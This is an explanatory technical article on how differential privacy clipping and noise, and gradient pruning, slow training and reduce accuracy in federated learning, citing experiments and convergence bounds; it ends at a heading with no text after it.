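# How differential privacy noise and gradient pruning slow federated learning and reduce its accuracy

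## How federated learning works and where privacy defences enter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate devices. For example, each phone trains its own copy of the model on the text or photos it already holds, then sends a central server only the changes to the model. The server combines the changes from many phones to improve the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google has since used it for next-word prediction on Android and Apple for speech recognition in Siri, while groups of hospitals and banks have trained models on records that each member keeps to itself.

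Each device keeps its data, but the model changes it sends depend on that data, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original text or images from those changes. Two common defences alter the changes to prevent this. Differential privacy limits the size of each device's contribution and adds random noise. Gradient pruning deletes the smallest numbers in the contribution. Both distort or remove information that the model learns from, so training tends to take longer or produce a less accurate model.

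### One round of federated averaging

A model can be treated as a list of d numbers called parameters. One of the small image classifiers in the 2016 experiments had 1,663,370 of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss, the average penalty for wrong answers on the training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient g, a list of d slopes. Each slope shows how the loss would change if its parameter rose slightly. SGD then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the step size η controls how far.

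Federated averaging, or FedAvg, spreads this work over N clients (phones or institutions) and proceeds in T rounds. Round t runs like this:

1. The server picks m of the N clients at random, the cohort, and sends each one the current parameters wₜ.
2. Each client starts from wₜ and takes several SGD steps on its own data, each of the form w ← w − ηg.
3. Client i, whose parameters have by now moved to wᵢ, returns its update Δᵢ = wᵢ − wₜ.
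4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)·Δᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of training examples on client i and n the number in the whole cohort, so clients with more data count for more. (In the original description the clients return their whole models and the server averages those, which comes to the same thing because all of them started from wₜ.)

Clients take several local steps between uploads to reduce communication. McMahan, Moore and colleagues assumed that a phone would upload at 1 MB/s or less, take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, and join only a few rounds a day. They therefore expected communication to limit training much more than computation. The extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with synchronized SGD, where clients send an update after every step.

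When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result performed badly. When the two models started from the same parameters, their average had a lower loss than either model. FedAvg gives all clients in a round the same starting parameters. Their updates still differ somewhat in direction because their data differ, as one person's typing does not resemble that of the whole population. Differential privacy noise and gradient pruning both interact with these differences.

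Training converges when the loss settles, so that further rounds change it very little. Theorists usually prove a more precise statement, that the length of the gradient shrinks towards zero, or towards some floor above zero, as T grows. Test accuracy is the share of examples kept out of training that the model gets right. A defence can slow convergence, so that the model needs more rounds to reach a given accuracy, or it can lower the accuracy that the model finally reaches, and it often does one without the other.

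### Why updates leak data

Each client computes its update from its own data, and the other inputs, such as the starting model and the step size, are usually known to everyone involved. McMahan, Moore and colleagues noted an extreme case in 2016, in which the nonzero entries of an update to some simple language models reveal exactly which words a person has typed. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed training images pixel by pixel, and texts token by token, from shared gradients, a technique known as gradient inversion.

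Averaging over a cohort blends many people's sentences into one update, but it is not a reliable safeguard for text on its own. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered up to 80.2% of clients' sentences word for word from the combined updates of language models. Their attacker was an ordinary participant and needed no access to the server, because every client receives the model before and after a round, and the difference between the two reveals the cohort's average update. Recovery fell towards zero once the cohort's text became very large relative to the model, so the 80.2% is a best case for the attacker.

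### Differential privacy, sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any output can depend on one record. Take a randomised procedure M that turns a dataset into an output, such as a trained model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

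Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The procedure must produce any given result with nearly the same probability whether or not a particular record is in the data. Someone who studies the result can therefore infer little about whether that record was included.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stricter privacy. When δ is zero, ε = 0.1 lets the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 1.1, ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide from Google, that practitioners usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning. The δ term allows for rare failures of the bound. In the worst case, each record has a probability δ of being fully exposed, so the guide recommends keeping δ far below one divided by the number of records.

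To meet the definition, one needs to know how much a single record could move the quantity about to be released. The sensitivity of a function f is the largest such movement:

S(f) = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖

The maximum runs over all pairs of datasets that differ in one record, and ‖x‖ is the length of the list x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Gaussian mechanism then releases f(D) after adding to each entry an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

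σ = S(f) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

This classical formula holds for ε below 1. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.5 it gives σ ≈ 9.7·S(f), and halving ε doubles the noise.

Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee of a differentially private output, so the server can use a private average to update the model, publish it and continue training. Privacy loss accumulates over repeated releases, however. Under the simplest rule, the ε values and δ values of all releases are each summed, so every training round uses part of the privacy budget.

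### Clipping and noise: DP-FedAvg and DP-SGD

In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) considered training as usual and adding noise once, to the finished model. They rejected this because nobody has a useful, tight bound on how far one record can move a neural network's final parameters, and enough noise to cover the worst case would make the model useless. They instead limited each record's influence during training.

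The gradients and updates of a neural network have no natural maximum length either, which makes their sensitivity unbounded. Clipping imposes a maximum:

clip(x, C) = x · min(1, C/‖x‖)

Clipping leaves an update x unchanged if its length is at most the clipping norm C, and otherwise shrinks it to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, for example, an update of length 4 has all its entries divided by 4. Adding or removing one client's clipped update can then change the sum of all the updates by at most C, whatever data the client holds. This bound is the sum's sensitivity, and the noise needs a standard deviation of z·C, where z is the noise multiplier.

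DP-FedAvg applies this to whole updates. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, kept the structure of federated averaging and changed a few steps. The server selects each client independently at random, so that the cohort has m members on average. Each selected client trains locally as before, clips its finished update to C and returns it. With equal weights for all clients, the server computes

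wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/m) · (Σᵢ clip(Δᵢ, C) + G)

where G is a list of d independent normal draws with standard deviation zC. The divisor is the expected size of the cohort. If the server divided by the actual size, one client's presence would change the divisor as well as the sum. The random selection helps privacy too: an outsider cannot know who took part in a round, and training can get by with a much smaller z than the 9.7 of the single release above.

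Some earlier schemes clipped the client's whole model. The update, which is the difference between the model the client returns and the one it received, is typically much shorter, so clipping it instead allows a smaller threshold C and less noise, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*. C is still hard to choose. A large C requires more noise, while a small C shortens so many updates that their average can point in the wrong direction, an error known as clipping bias. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, lists noise and clipping bias among the main ways privacy protection reduces accuracy.

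In their 2017 experiment, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model on data from 763,430 users. Without privacy, it reached 17.5% accuracy in 4,120 rounds with 100 users each. With (4.6, 10⁻⁹)-differential privacy, it reached the same accuracy in 4,980 rounds, but these averaged 5,000 users each, so total computation rose about sixtyfold. The model kept its accuracy because the dataset had enough users for these larger rounds, which a project with a few thousand clients could not have run.

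DP-SGD, the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, works at a finer grain. In federated learning each client can run it during local training. For a batch of b examples with gradients g₁ to g_b, one local step becomes

w ← w − (η/b) · (Σⱼ clip(gⱼ, C) + G)

Here C limits the gradient of each example, and at every step the client draws fresh noise G, again with standard deviation zC. Engineers also clip gradients to keep training stable, and for that purpose they can clip after averaging the batch. For privacy, they must clip each example's gradient before averaging, because one unusual example could otherwise dominate the average.

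### Which records the guarantee covers

The definition of differential privacy does not specify what counts as a record, the unit by which D and D′ differ. Sample-level privacy treats one training example, such as a scan or a sentence, as a record, while client-level privacy treats a client's entire dataset as one. DP-FedAvg gives client-level privacy because it bounds each client's whole update, and DP-SGD on the client gives sample-level privacy.

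On phones, sample-level privacy protects people much less than client-level privacy does. A person may contribute thousands of typed words to a keyboard model and may type the same sensitive phrase many times, so hiding any single example hides very little. A sample-level guarantee can be converted into a client-level one, but it becomes much weaker. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, where each user supplies at most 20 examples, a sample-level guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a user-level guarantee of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. Sample-level privacy makes more sense for a handful of hospitals, where each client is an institution with a large dataset and the people who need protection are the patients behind the individual records.

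Zhang and colleagues doubt that adding noise at every local step is worthwhile even there, because doing so significantly degrades the model and the intermediate steps never leave the client. With noise at every step, though, the update already has its sample-level guarantee when it leaves the hospital, so the hospital doesn't need to trust the server to add noise.

### Where the noise goes in

Whether to trust the server is a separate choice from the unit of privacy. With central noise, as in DP-FedAvg above, the server receives clipped but otherwise exact updates and adds the noise itself. The noise in the average has standard deviation zC/m per parameter. This protects people from anyone who sees the resulting models, including other clients, but not from the server's operator.

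Local noise removes the need for that trust because each client adds the full amount, with standard deviation zC, before sending anything. The m independent noises partly cancel in the average but leave a standard deviation of zC/√m, which is √m times the standard deviation with central noise. That is ten times the noise for a cohort of 100 and about seventy times for 5,000. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore warn of severe losses in accuracy.

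With distributed noise, each client adds a share with standard deviation zC/√m, and the shares sum to exactly the noise that a trusted central server would have added. One share is too small to protect anyone, so the scheme depends on secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol in which clients hide their updates under random masks that cancel in the sum. The server sees only the total. Secure aggregation works on whole numbers, but updates and Gaussian noise include fractions. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) had clients round their updates and add a whole-number version of Gaussian noise, and essentially matched the accuracy of central noise with less than 16 bits per value.

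In *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) describe how Google deployed distributed differential privacy in an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. They concede that a malicious server could still bypass this protection, for instance by filling the cohort with fake clients that add no noise.

In a more recent system that Daly and colleagues built for Google's Android keyboard, phones upload encrypted training data to trusted execution environments, which are areas of server hardware whose contents the operator cannot read. All the training happens there, with central noise, and devices can check beforehand which programs may use their data. The keyboard models trained faster and reached better accuracy on smaller privacy budgets. However, the system requires a different kind of trust, in the hardware, and it fits the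 usual meaning of federated learning only loosely because clients no longer send updates.

### Pruning and the missing guarantee

In gradient pruning, the client sorts the d entries of its update by magnitude, sets the smallest to zero and sends the rest. The process is deterministic. The pruning ratio p is the share of entries set to zero, so at p = 0.9 an update with a million entries keeps its 100,000 largest. Engineers first used pruning to save bandwidth. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues proposed it as a defence, the most effective one they found that left the training setting unchanged.

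Adding noise can give the guarantee defined above, but pruning alone does not, because pruning the same update twice gives the same result. If adding one record changes the pruned update at all, an observer who knows both possible results can tell the two datasets apart with certainty, and no finite ε satisfies the inequality for any δ below 1. Clipping without noise has the same problem. In one test by Shrikanth and colleagues, the attacker recovered 100 of 128 sentences with clipping alone, as many as with no defence, but recovered none exactly at any noise level they tried.

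Pruning can therefore be judged only by experiment, and a defence that stops today's attack may not stop the next. In *SVDefense* (2025), an attacker reconstructs the data better by applying the same pruning to the guessed gradients, and in *MineGrad* (2026), even pruning at p = 0.99 did not affect reconstruction. Noise calibrated to C protects against any attack, including future ones, but the protection weakens as ε grows. Google's text-selection models had an ε in the hundreds, which bounds probabilities so loosely that it guarantees almost nothing. Hartmann and Kairouz call the guarantee relatively weak, so they also measured how strongly the models memorised planted sequences, and found that even low amounts of noise cut memorisation by more than half.

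## How clipping changes the direction of training

Clipping bias can move a model away from its best parameters even without added noise. It arises because each client shortens its own update without knowing how long the others are.

### An example with three clients

A model with a single parameter x is enough to produce the bias. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example with three clients whose losses are lowest at different values of x:

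| Client | Loss | Client's own best x | Gradient at x = 0 | Gradient clipped to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½(x − 4)² | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | ½(2x − 1)² | ½ | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | ½(6x + 1)² | −1/6 | 6 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 0 | −1 |

The total loss is lowest at x = 0, where it equals 9. The three gradients cancel there, so ordinary training with one local step per round settles at that point. If each client clips its gradient to length 1, the sum at x = 0 is −1 instead of 0. SGD moves against the gradient, so x rises until it reaches ½. There, client 2's gradient is zero, while client 1's gradient of −3.5 and client 3's gradient of 24 are clipped to −1 and 1 and cancel. The total loss is now 14.1. Client 3 fares worst, with its loss rising from 0.5 to 8.

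Clipping gave client 3's gradient of 24 no more weight than client 1's gradient of 3.5. When C is small enough that nearly every gradient exceeds it, the update depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients, and a one-parameter model drifts towards the median of the clients' own best points, which here is ½. Zhang and colleagues note that clipping the gradient of a squared loss amounts to training on a Huber loss, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. In federated learning, clipping reduces the influence of a client with an unusually large gradient whether its data is faulty or just unlike most other clients' data.

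Clipping can also help. Clients in federated averaging usually take many local steps, and Zhang and colleagues considered the extreme case in which each client trains until it reaches its own best point. Without clipping, the server averages the clients' best points, 4, ½ and −1/6, and gets x = 13/9, where the total loss is 51.8. That value is much too high for client 3, whose loss is by far the steepest, but its update depends only on the distance to its best point, not on how steep its loss is. With updates clipped to length 1, training settles at x = 2/3 with a loss of 18.1. At that point, clipping shrinks client 1's update from 3⅓ to 1, and the other clients' updates of −1/6 and −5/6 cancel it. The clipped average is better because, in this example, the client with the longest update has the flattest loss. Long local training already biases the average when clients' data differ, and clipping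 can offset part of that error or add to it.

In some cases clipping stops training altogether. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback For Clipping with Fast Rates* (Islamov, Horváth and colleagues, 2025) repeats an older example in which two clients have the losses ½(x − 3)² and ½(x + 3)², so the best shared point is x = 0. When the two gradients are clipped to length 1, they are −1 and 1 at every x between −2 and 2, so they cancel and a model that starts in that range never moves.

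Some earlier schemes clipped whole models, which can keep training from reaching the best shared model whatever the step size and number of local steps. Suppose that C = 1 and that three clients have squared losses with the same curvature, minimized at −½, −½ and 7. Their average loss is lowest at 2, but each client returns a model of length at most 1, so the average of the returned models can never reach 2.

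### Why differences in update length matter

Let αᵢ = min(1, C/‖Δᵢ‖) be the factor by which client i shrinks its update. If every client had the same factor, clipping would shorten the average update without changing its direction. In the three-client example, the factors at x = 0 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/6. If all three clients had used the average factor, 11/36, their gradients would still have cancelled.

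Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the length of the gradient over the course of DP-FedAvg training, and clipping enters it mainly through the differences between these factors:

(4B²/T) · Σₜ E[(1/N) Σᵢ (|αᵢ − α̃ᵢ| + |α̃ᵢ − ᾱ|)]

Here B is the greatest length any gradient can have, and E is the average over the random choices made in training. α̃ᵢ is the factor client i would apply to its expected update, meaning its average update over all the batches it might have drawn. ᾱ is the mean of α̃ᵢ over all N clients.

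The difference |αᵢ − α̃ᵢ| comes from random variation within a client. With other batches, the same client would have computed a longer or shorter update and shrunk it by a different factor. This difference disappears if the client computes every gradient on all its data (full-batch training). The difference |α̃ᵢ − ᾱ| arises because clients' expected updates differ in length. Full-batch training does not remove it, and Zhang and colleagues call it unavoidable. It can be large when clients have very different data, because their updates may then differ greatly in length.

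The theorem bounds the squared length of the gradient multiplied by ᾱ. If clients halve their updates on average, the bound on the squared length itself doubles. Clipping therefore slows training, as a smaller step size would, in addition to changing its direction. The theorem also depends on the limit B, which doesn't exist for squared losses like those of the three clients, because their gradients keep growing as x moves away from the best point.

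### Accuracy lost to clipping alone

To measure the effect on real networks, Zhang and colleagues first trained with ordinary federated averaging and recorded the average length of the updates. They then set C to half that average and trained again with the same settings, adding no noise. They used two image classifiers: AlexNet, a plain convolutional network, and ResNet-18, a deeper one with skip connections that carry signals past some of its layers. The datasets were the handwritten digits of EMNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

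| Network and dataset | Homogeneous data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, EMNIST | 0.19 | 3.60 |
| ResNet-18, EMNIST | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.83 | 7.30 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 1.55 |

The EMNIST rows are better evidence than the CIFAR-10 rows that heterogeneity makes clipping more harmful. In the heterogeneous version of EMNIST, each client had 230 examples of each of two digits and about five of each of the others. Zhang and colleagues also label one CIFAR-10 split heterogeneous, but by their description it gave each client 50 photographs instead of 500, still spread evenly over the ten classes. The larger losses in that column may come from the smaller local datasets rather than from differences between clients' data.

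AlexNet lost far more accuracy than ResNet-18 in every setting, and differences in update length may explain why. Zhang and colleagues plotted every client's update at round 16 and found that the lengths were closer together for ResNet-18 than for AlexNet, and closer together on EMNIST than on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell less where the lengths were closer together, as the theorem would suggest, because clipping shrinks updates of similar length by similar factors and so leaves the direction of their average nearly unchanged.

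A larger run, with 1,920 clients and 80 in each round, added two more networks. On heterogeneous EMNIST, clipping lowered accuracy by 1.84 points for a simple two-layer network, 1.47 for AlexNet and 0.35 for MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.15 points. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that convolutions, skip connections and greater depth make clients' updates more alike. The evidence is a correlation over a handful of networks, and it does not settle which network to use for private training, because the noise reduced accuracy most in the largest of them.

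### Choosing the clipping norm

The noise has standard deviation zC, so a larger C reduces the bias but raises the noise in proportion. Once C exceeds the length of the longest update, clipping causes no bias, and raising C further only adds noise.

Lowering the step size can keep updates from being clipped, but it also makes the noise larger relative to them. In the three-client example with one local step, the updates at x = 0 have lengths 4η, 2η and 6η. If η is at most C/6, none of them exceeds C, and training can settle at the best point. Zhang and colleagues proved that suitable settings of this kind exist for every linear regression problem. The relative noise grows because the noise is proportional to C, which stays fixed while the updates shrink. Raising C at a fixed step size would also increase the relative noise.

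Many proofs avoid the choice by assuming that gradients never exceed a known length and setting C to that length. In *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives*, Das, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can verify or compute such a limit in practice, so engineers have to tune C by trial. In their experiments they tried six values between about 16 and 500. They also proved convergence for convex losses (those with a single valley) without assuming a limit on gradient length, but their result requires C to exceed a level that grows with the heterogeneity of the clients. For the three-client example with one local step, that level is about 68, although the longest gradient at the best point is only 6. With C that large, no gradients are clipped near the best point, but the noise has to be correspondingly large.

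The number of local steps also matters. An update is roughly the sum of the gradients along a client's path, and for convex losses those gradients tend to shrink as the client approaches its own best point. The C needed to avoid clipping therefore grows more slowly than the number of steps, so several local steps give more progress for the same noise. Das and colleagues found that, under some extra assumptions, it is best to take as many local steps as their theorem allows if the model starts far from its best point and the clients are similar enough, and one local step per round otherwise.

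Letting C grow during training does not resolve the conflict either. Random gradients are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are extremely long, and this is common in language models. In the established proofs that clipped SGD reaches the exact optimum under such conditions, C grows with the total number of steps, so the noise would grow too. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2025) studies training on a single machine with C held fixed, as the Gaussian mechanism requires. It proves that training approaches the solution faster than earlier bounds implied, but only to within a certain distance. Clipping bias and noise both contribute to that distance, and the choice of C balances them.

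### The error that more rounds do not remove

According to *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026), most convergence proofs for private training leave out this bias. The proofs typically assume that gradient lengths are limited, or that C is so large that clipping never takes effect. Several analyses from 2026 include clipping explicitly, and all find an error that remains however long training lasts.

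Chen, Liang and Tu (2026), in *When Differential Privacy Meets Wireless Federated Learning*, studied clients that send their gradients by radio, with the noise of the channel serving as the privacy noise. Each client clips the gradient of every example. Up to a constant factor, the remaining clipping bias in their bound is

min{a + b, (a² + b²)/C}

where a measures how much the gradients of single examples vary within a client and b how much the clients' average gradients differ from one another. If a and b both equal 1, the bias term is 2 at C = 1 and 0.5 at C = 4. Neither the step size nor the number of rounds appears in it. Chen and colleagues tested only the privacy side of their theory by simulation, so the size of this error in real training remains open.

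*Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) covers models whose parameters must stay on a curved surface, and it separates two effects of clipping. Clipping biases each client's update differently, so the bias of a random cohort varies from round to round. This variation fades as T grows and vanishes if all N clients take part. The systematic part of the bias forms a floor that depends on C and does not shrink with T.

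*Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives a similar result for clients that clip each example's gradient and add their own noise. The lasting error in its bound depends on whether each example's gradient shrinks by the same factor as the overall gradient would. It usually does not, because a client clips without knowing the overall gradient. In the squared form of the bound, the clipping error also multiplies the noise error, so each makes the other worse. However, the proof assumes limited gradient lengths, and the method built on it, which selects clients partly by privacy budget, leaves out the clipping error to keep the optimisation simple.

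### Adaptive clipping

Updates usually get shorter as training approaches a solution, so a C that suits the first rounds is often too large for later ones. Adaptive clipping adjusts C during training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework*, have the server set C from the statistics of past updates. They report more stable training and better accuracy than with a fixed C on the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10.

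Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam (2026), in *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism*, gave each client a separate clipping threshold for every layer of the network in every round, equal to the median length of that layer's gradients over the client's examples. Training took 2,270 rounds, compared with 2,436 with a fixed threshold and 2,082 without privacy, and the test loss fell from 0.0055 to 0.00007. However, the task was very small, since the model only had to learn the rule y = x₁ + x₂ + 1 from artificial data.

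Wei and colleagues' privacy guarantee is also weaker than it looks. They compute the medians from the raw gradients without noise, and the guarantee holds only if one takes the medians as given. But the medians depend on private data and determine how much noise each client adds, so the amount of noise can reveal something about the client. A server can avoid this by estimating typical update lengths from noisy counts, which uses a little of the privacy budget. The stated ε of 0.1 also covers only one layer in one round. Under the simplest rule, which adds the ε of each round, the total for a single layer is 227 after 2,270 rounds.

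Adapting the clipping threshold C does not remove the bias. Setting C to the median gradient norm still clips about half of the per-example gradients in every round, and it shrinks them by different factors.

### Normalising every update

Das and colleagues proposed replacing clipping with normalisation, which scales every update to length exactly C:

norm(x, C) = C · x/‖x‖

Normalisation has the same sensitivity as clipping, so it needs the same noise. The two methods differ only for updates shorter than C. Clipping leaves these updates short, so late in training the noise can become many times longer than the updates. Normalisation stretches them to length C, which keeps the signal-to-noise ratio from collapsing.

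Das and colleagues compared the methods on simple linear classifiers with 3,000 to 5,000 clients, each holding images from at most five classes. They tuned C separately for each method. At ε = 5, normalisation improved accuracy by 2.1 points on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. At ε = 1.5 the gains were only 0.9 to 1.4 points. In a test on artificial data, normalisation helped most when C was too large, so it helps partly by making a poor choice of C less harmful.

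The guarantee for normalisation is harder to interpret. In theory, normalisation lowers the error from a poor starting point, but Das and colleagues could not say in general whether it handles heterogeneity better or worse than clipping. Their theorem, which covers only convex losses, divides each client's excess loss by the length of its update, so a good value in the theorem does not guarantee a low average loss. In the three-client example, normalisation keeps only the sign of each gradient, so x again moves towards ½ instead of 0. It cannot settle there, because client 2's update keeps its full length on either side of ½ and pushes x back and forth.

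### Error feedback for clipping

Error feedback keeps the part of an update that clipping removed and sends it later. In Clip21, each client stores a running estimate of its own gradient, and the server stores the average of these estimates. In every round, the client computes its new gradient, subtracts its estimate, clips the difference and sends it to the server. The client adds the clipped difference to its estimate, and the server updates its average to match and uses that average to update the model.

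The two-client example that stalled under ordinary clipping shows how this works. At x = 1 the true gradients are −2 and 4. Both estimates start at 0, C = 1, and the step size is so small that x barely moves. The estimates are −1 and 1 after one round and −2 and 2 after two, so their average is still 0. In the third round client 2's estimate reaches 3 and the average becomes ½, so x starts to fall towards 0. In the fourth round the estimates match the true gradients. After that, each gradient stays within C of its estimate, so clipping has no further effect.

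Clip21 works with full-batch gradients, but Islamov and colleagues (2025) showed that it can fail with the random batches used in real training. Batch gradients vary around their average, and the deviations keep exceeding the clipping threshold C. If the deviations are asymmetric, they no longer average to zero after clipping. On a simple convex problem, Clip21 started close to the solution and moved away from it, and adding clients did not help.

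Their remedy, Clip21-SGD2M, adds momentum, a running average, in two places. Each client averages its gradients over many rounds before comparing them with its estimate, which smooths out the randomness of the batches. The server also dampens the differences it receives, because the privacy noise in them would otherwise build up in its stored average. For full-batch training without noise, Islamov and colleagues proved that clipping stops having any effect after a number of rounds proportional to the largest initial gradient divided by C. In that setting, a small C slows training but doesn't cause a permanent error.

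With local noise, Clip21-SGD2M has the best known error bound when the model has many more parameters than there are clients, as large models do. The proof allows clients' data to differ by any amount and their gradients to be any length. It assumes that losses are smooth and that very large random deviations in the gradients are rare, which excludes heavy-tailed gradients. A related method that combines error feedback with smoothed normalisation also allows any difference between clients' data, but it needs full-batch gradients. According to a 2026 comparison by Islamov and colleagues, its bound also contains an error that depends on how well the clients' first estimates match their true gradients.

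Clip21-SGD2M cannot use the random selection described in the previous section to reduce noise, because its stored estimates and averages carry information about a client's data from round to round. With ordinary clipped SGD, using a random 1% of the data at each step would reduce the noise needed to roughly a hundredth. The theory behind Clip21-SGD2M's guarantee also requires every client to take part in every round, which suits a group of hospitals much better than millions of phones.

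Error feedback had a clear advantage mainly in the experiments without privacy noise. On CIFAR-10, ordinary clipping lost accuracy steadily as the clipping threshold C shrank, while both error-feedback methods stayed much more stable, and Clip21-SGD2M did better than Clip21 at the smallest values. With privacy noise, Islamov and colleagues tested only two small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits, split among 25 clients, with ε between 3 and 27. Clip21-SGD2M was slightly better than ordinary clipping on one network and equal to it on the other. The researchers set δ to 10⁻³, which is loose for a dataset of 60,000 images, since the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/60,000.

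## How noise in each round slows training

Differential privacy noise makes each round's update point partly in a random direction, so the server must take smaller steps. While the noise and the step size stay fixed, the noise also keeps the loss from falling below a certain level. Unlike clipping, it does not push the model in a consistently wrong direction, because it averages to zero.

### How long the noise is

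Central noise has standard deviation s = zC/m in each parameter of the average update. That can be a tiny number, but each of the d parameters receives its own error. The squared length of the noise is the sum of d squared errors that average s² each, so its length is about

s√d = zC√d/m

With a million parameters, this length typically varies by less than 0.1% from round to round.

The signal, meaning the average of the clipped updates, does not grow with d in this way, because each update has length at most C and so their average does too. For a model with 1,000,000 parameters and C = z = 1, the noise has length 10 with 100 clients, which is ten times the longest possible signal, and length 0.1 with 10,000 clients, which is a tenth of it.

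Cosine similarity measures how much of the signal's direction survives. It is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space with a million dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any given one, so the signal and the noise form the two short sides of a right triangle. If the signal has length ‖g‖, the cosine similarity between the noisy average and the true one is

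‖g‖/√(‖g‖² + ds²)

When the signal is as long as possible, this is about 0.1 with 100 clients and 0.995 with 10,000. Real signals are shorter because the clients' updates partly cancel. If 10,000 updates pointed in unrelated directions, their average would have a length of about 0.01, a tenth of the noise's length.

*Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reports measured signal-to-noise ratios for training on pooled data, where the batch size has the same effect as m. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.68 with batches of 2,048 images and 1.75 with 4,096. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, it was only 0.12 and 0.20 for the same batch sizes. Doubling the batch would double the ratio if the signal and z stayed the same, but on CIFAR-100 the average gradient became shorter as the batch grew.

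Every parameter receives the same level of noise, but the signal is often concentrated in a few directions. In one image classifier, adding noise raised the gradient's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of its strength, from about 11 to about 197. Signal strength can also differ greatly between parts of a model. *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) describes a speech model whose audio encoder updates were about ten times weaker than its language model updates. Clients clipped the two parts together, so both received the same level of noise, and the encoder's signal-to-noise ratio was about a tenth of the language model's. Noise dominated the encoder's updates through all 40 rounds.

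### The cost of adding noise on the client

Local noise has a standard deviation of zC/√m per parameter, √m times that of central noise. For the same million-parameter model:

| Cohort | Length of central noise | Length of local noise | Best cosine similarity, central | Best cosine similarity, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.995 | 0.1 |

A training round with local noise needs m² clients to match a round with central noise and m clients. Matching a central cohort of 1,000 would take a million clients per round.

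For sample-level privacy, where each client adds noise during local training, the client's batch size b affects the averaged noise more than the number of clients m does. According to *PAC-DP* (2026), the variance of this noise is proportional to z²C²/(mb²). Doubling the batch size therefore halves the noise's standard deviation, while doubling the number of clients reduces it by only about 30%.

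Local noise gives some extra protection against an outsider who sees only the average, because the average contains the combined noise of all the clients. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that, at the same noise scale and clipping norm, a local budget of ε for each of n participants corresponds to a central budget of roughly ε/√n. With 100 participants, a local ε of 10 is therefore similar to a central ε of 1. Comparing the two methods without accounting for this difference is misleading.

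Local noise can remove the benefit of training together. *Private Computation Space* (2026) compares several ways of training on agricultural data. In fine-tuning an existing model, local noise gave worse results than having each site train alone, while results with central noise remained usable. On a regression task, federated training without noise reached an R² of 0.88, meaning the model explained 88% of the variation in the quantity it predicted. With local noise, R² reached 0.83, but only at ε ≈ 63, which guarantees almost no privacy. With central noise at a moderate ε, accuracy came close to that of training on pooled data.

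Distributed noise matches central noise because the variances of its shares add. The sum of m shares, each with variance z²C²/m, has variance z²C². *DP-Hype* (2025) uses this rule to search for good training settings without a trusted server.

The scheme depends on clients staying connected. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that when clients drop out, their shares of the noise are lost, which can weaken the formal guarantee without anyone noticing. If 10% of the shares are missing, the noise variance falls by 10% and the standard deviation by about 5%. Clients can add slightly larger shares to compensate, but then the model receives too much noise whenever everyone stays connected.

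### Why training still progresses

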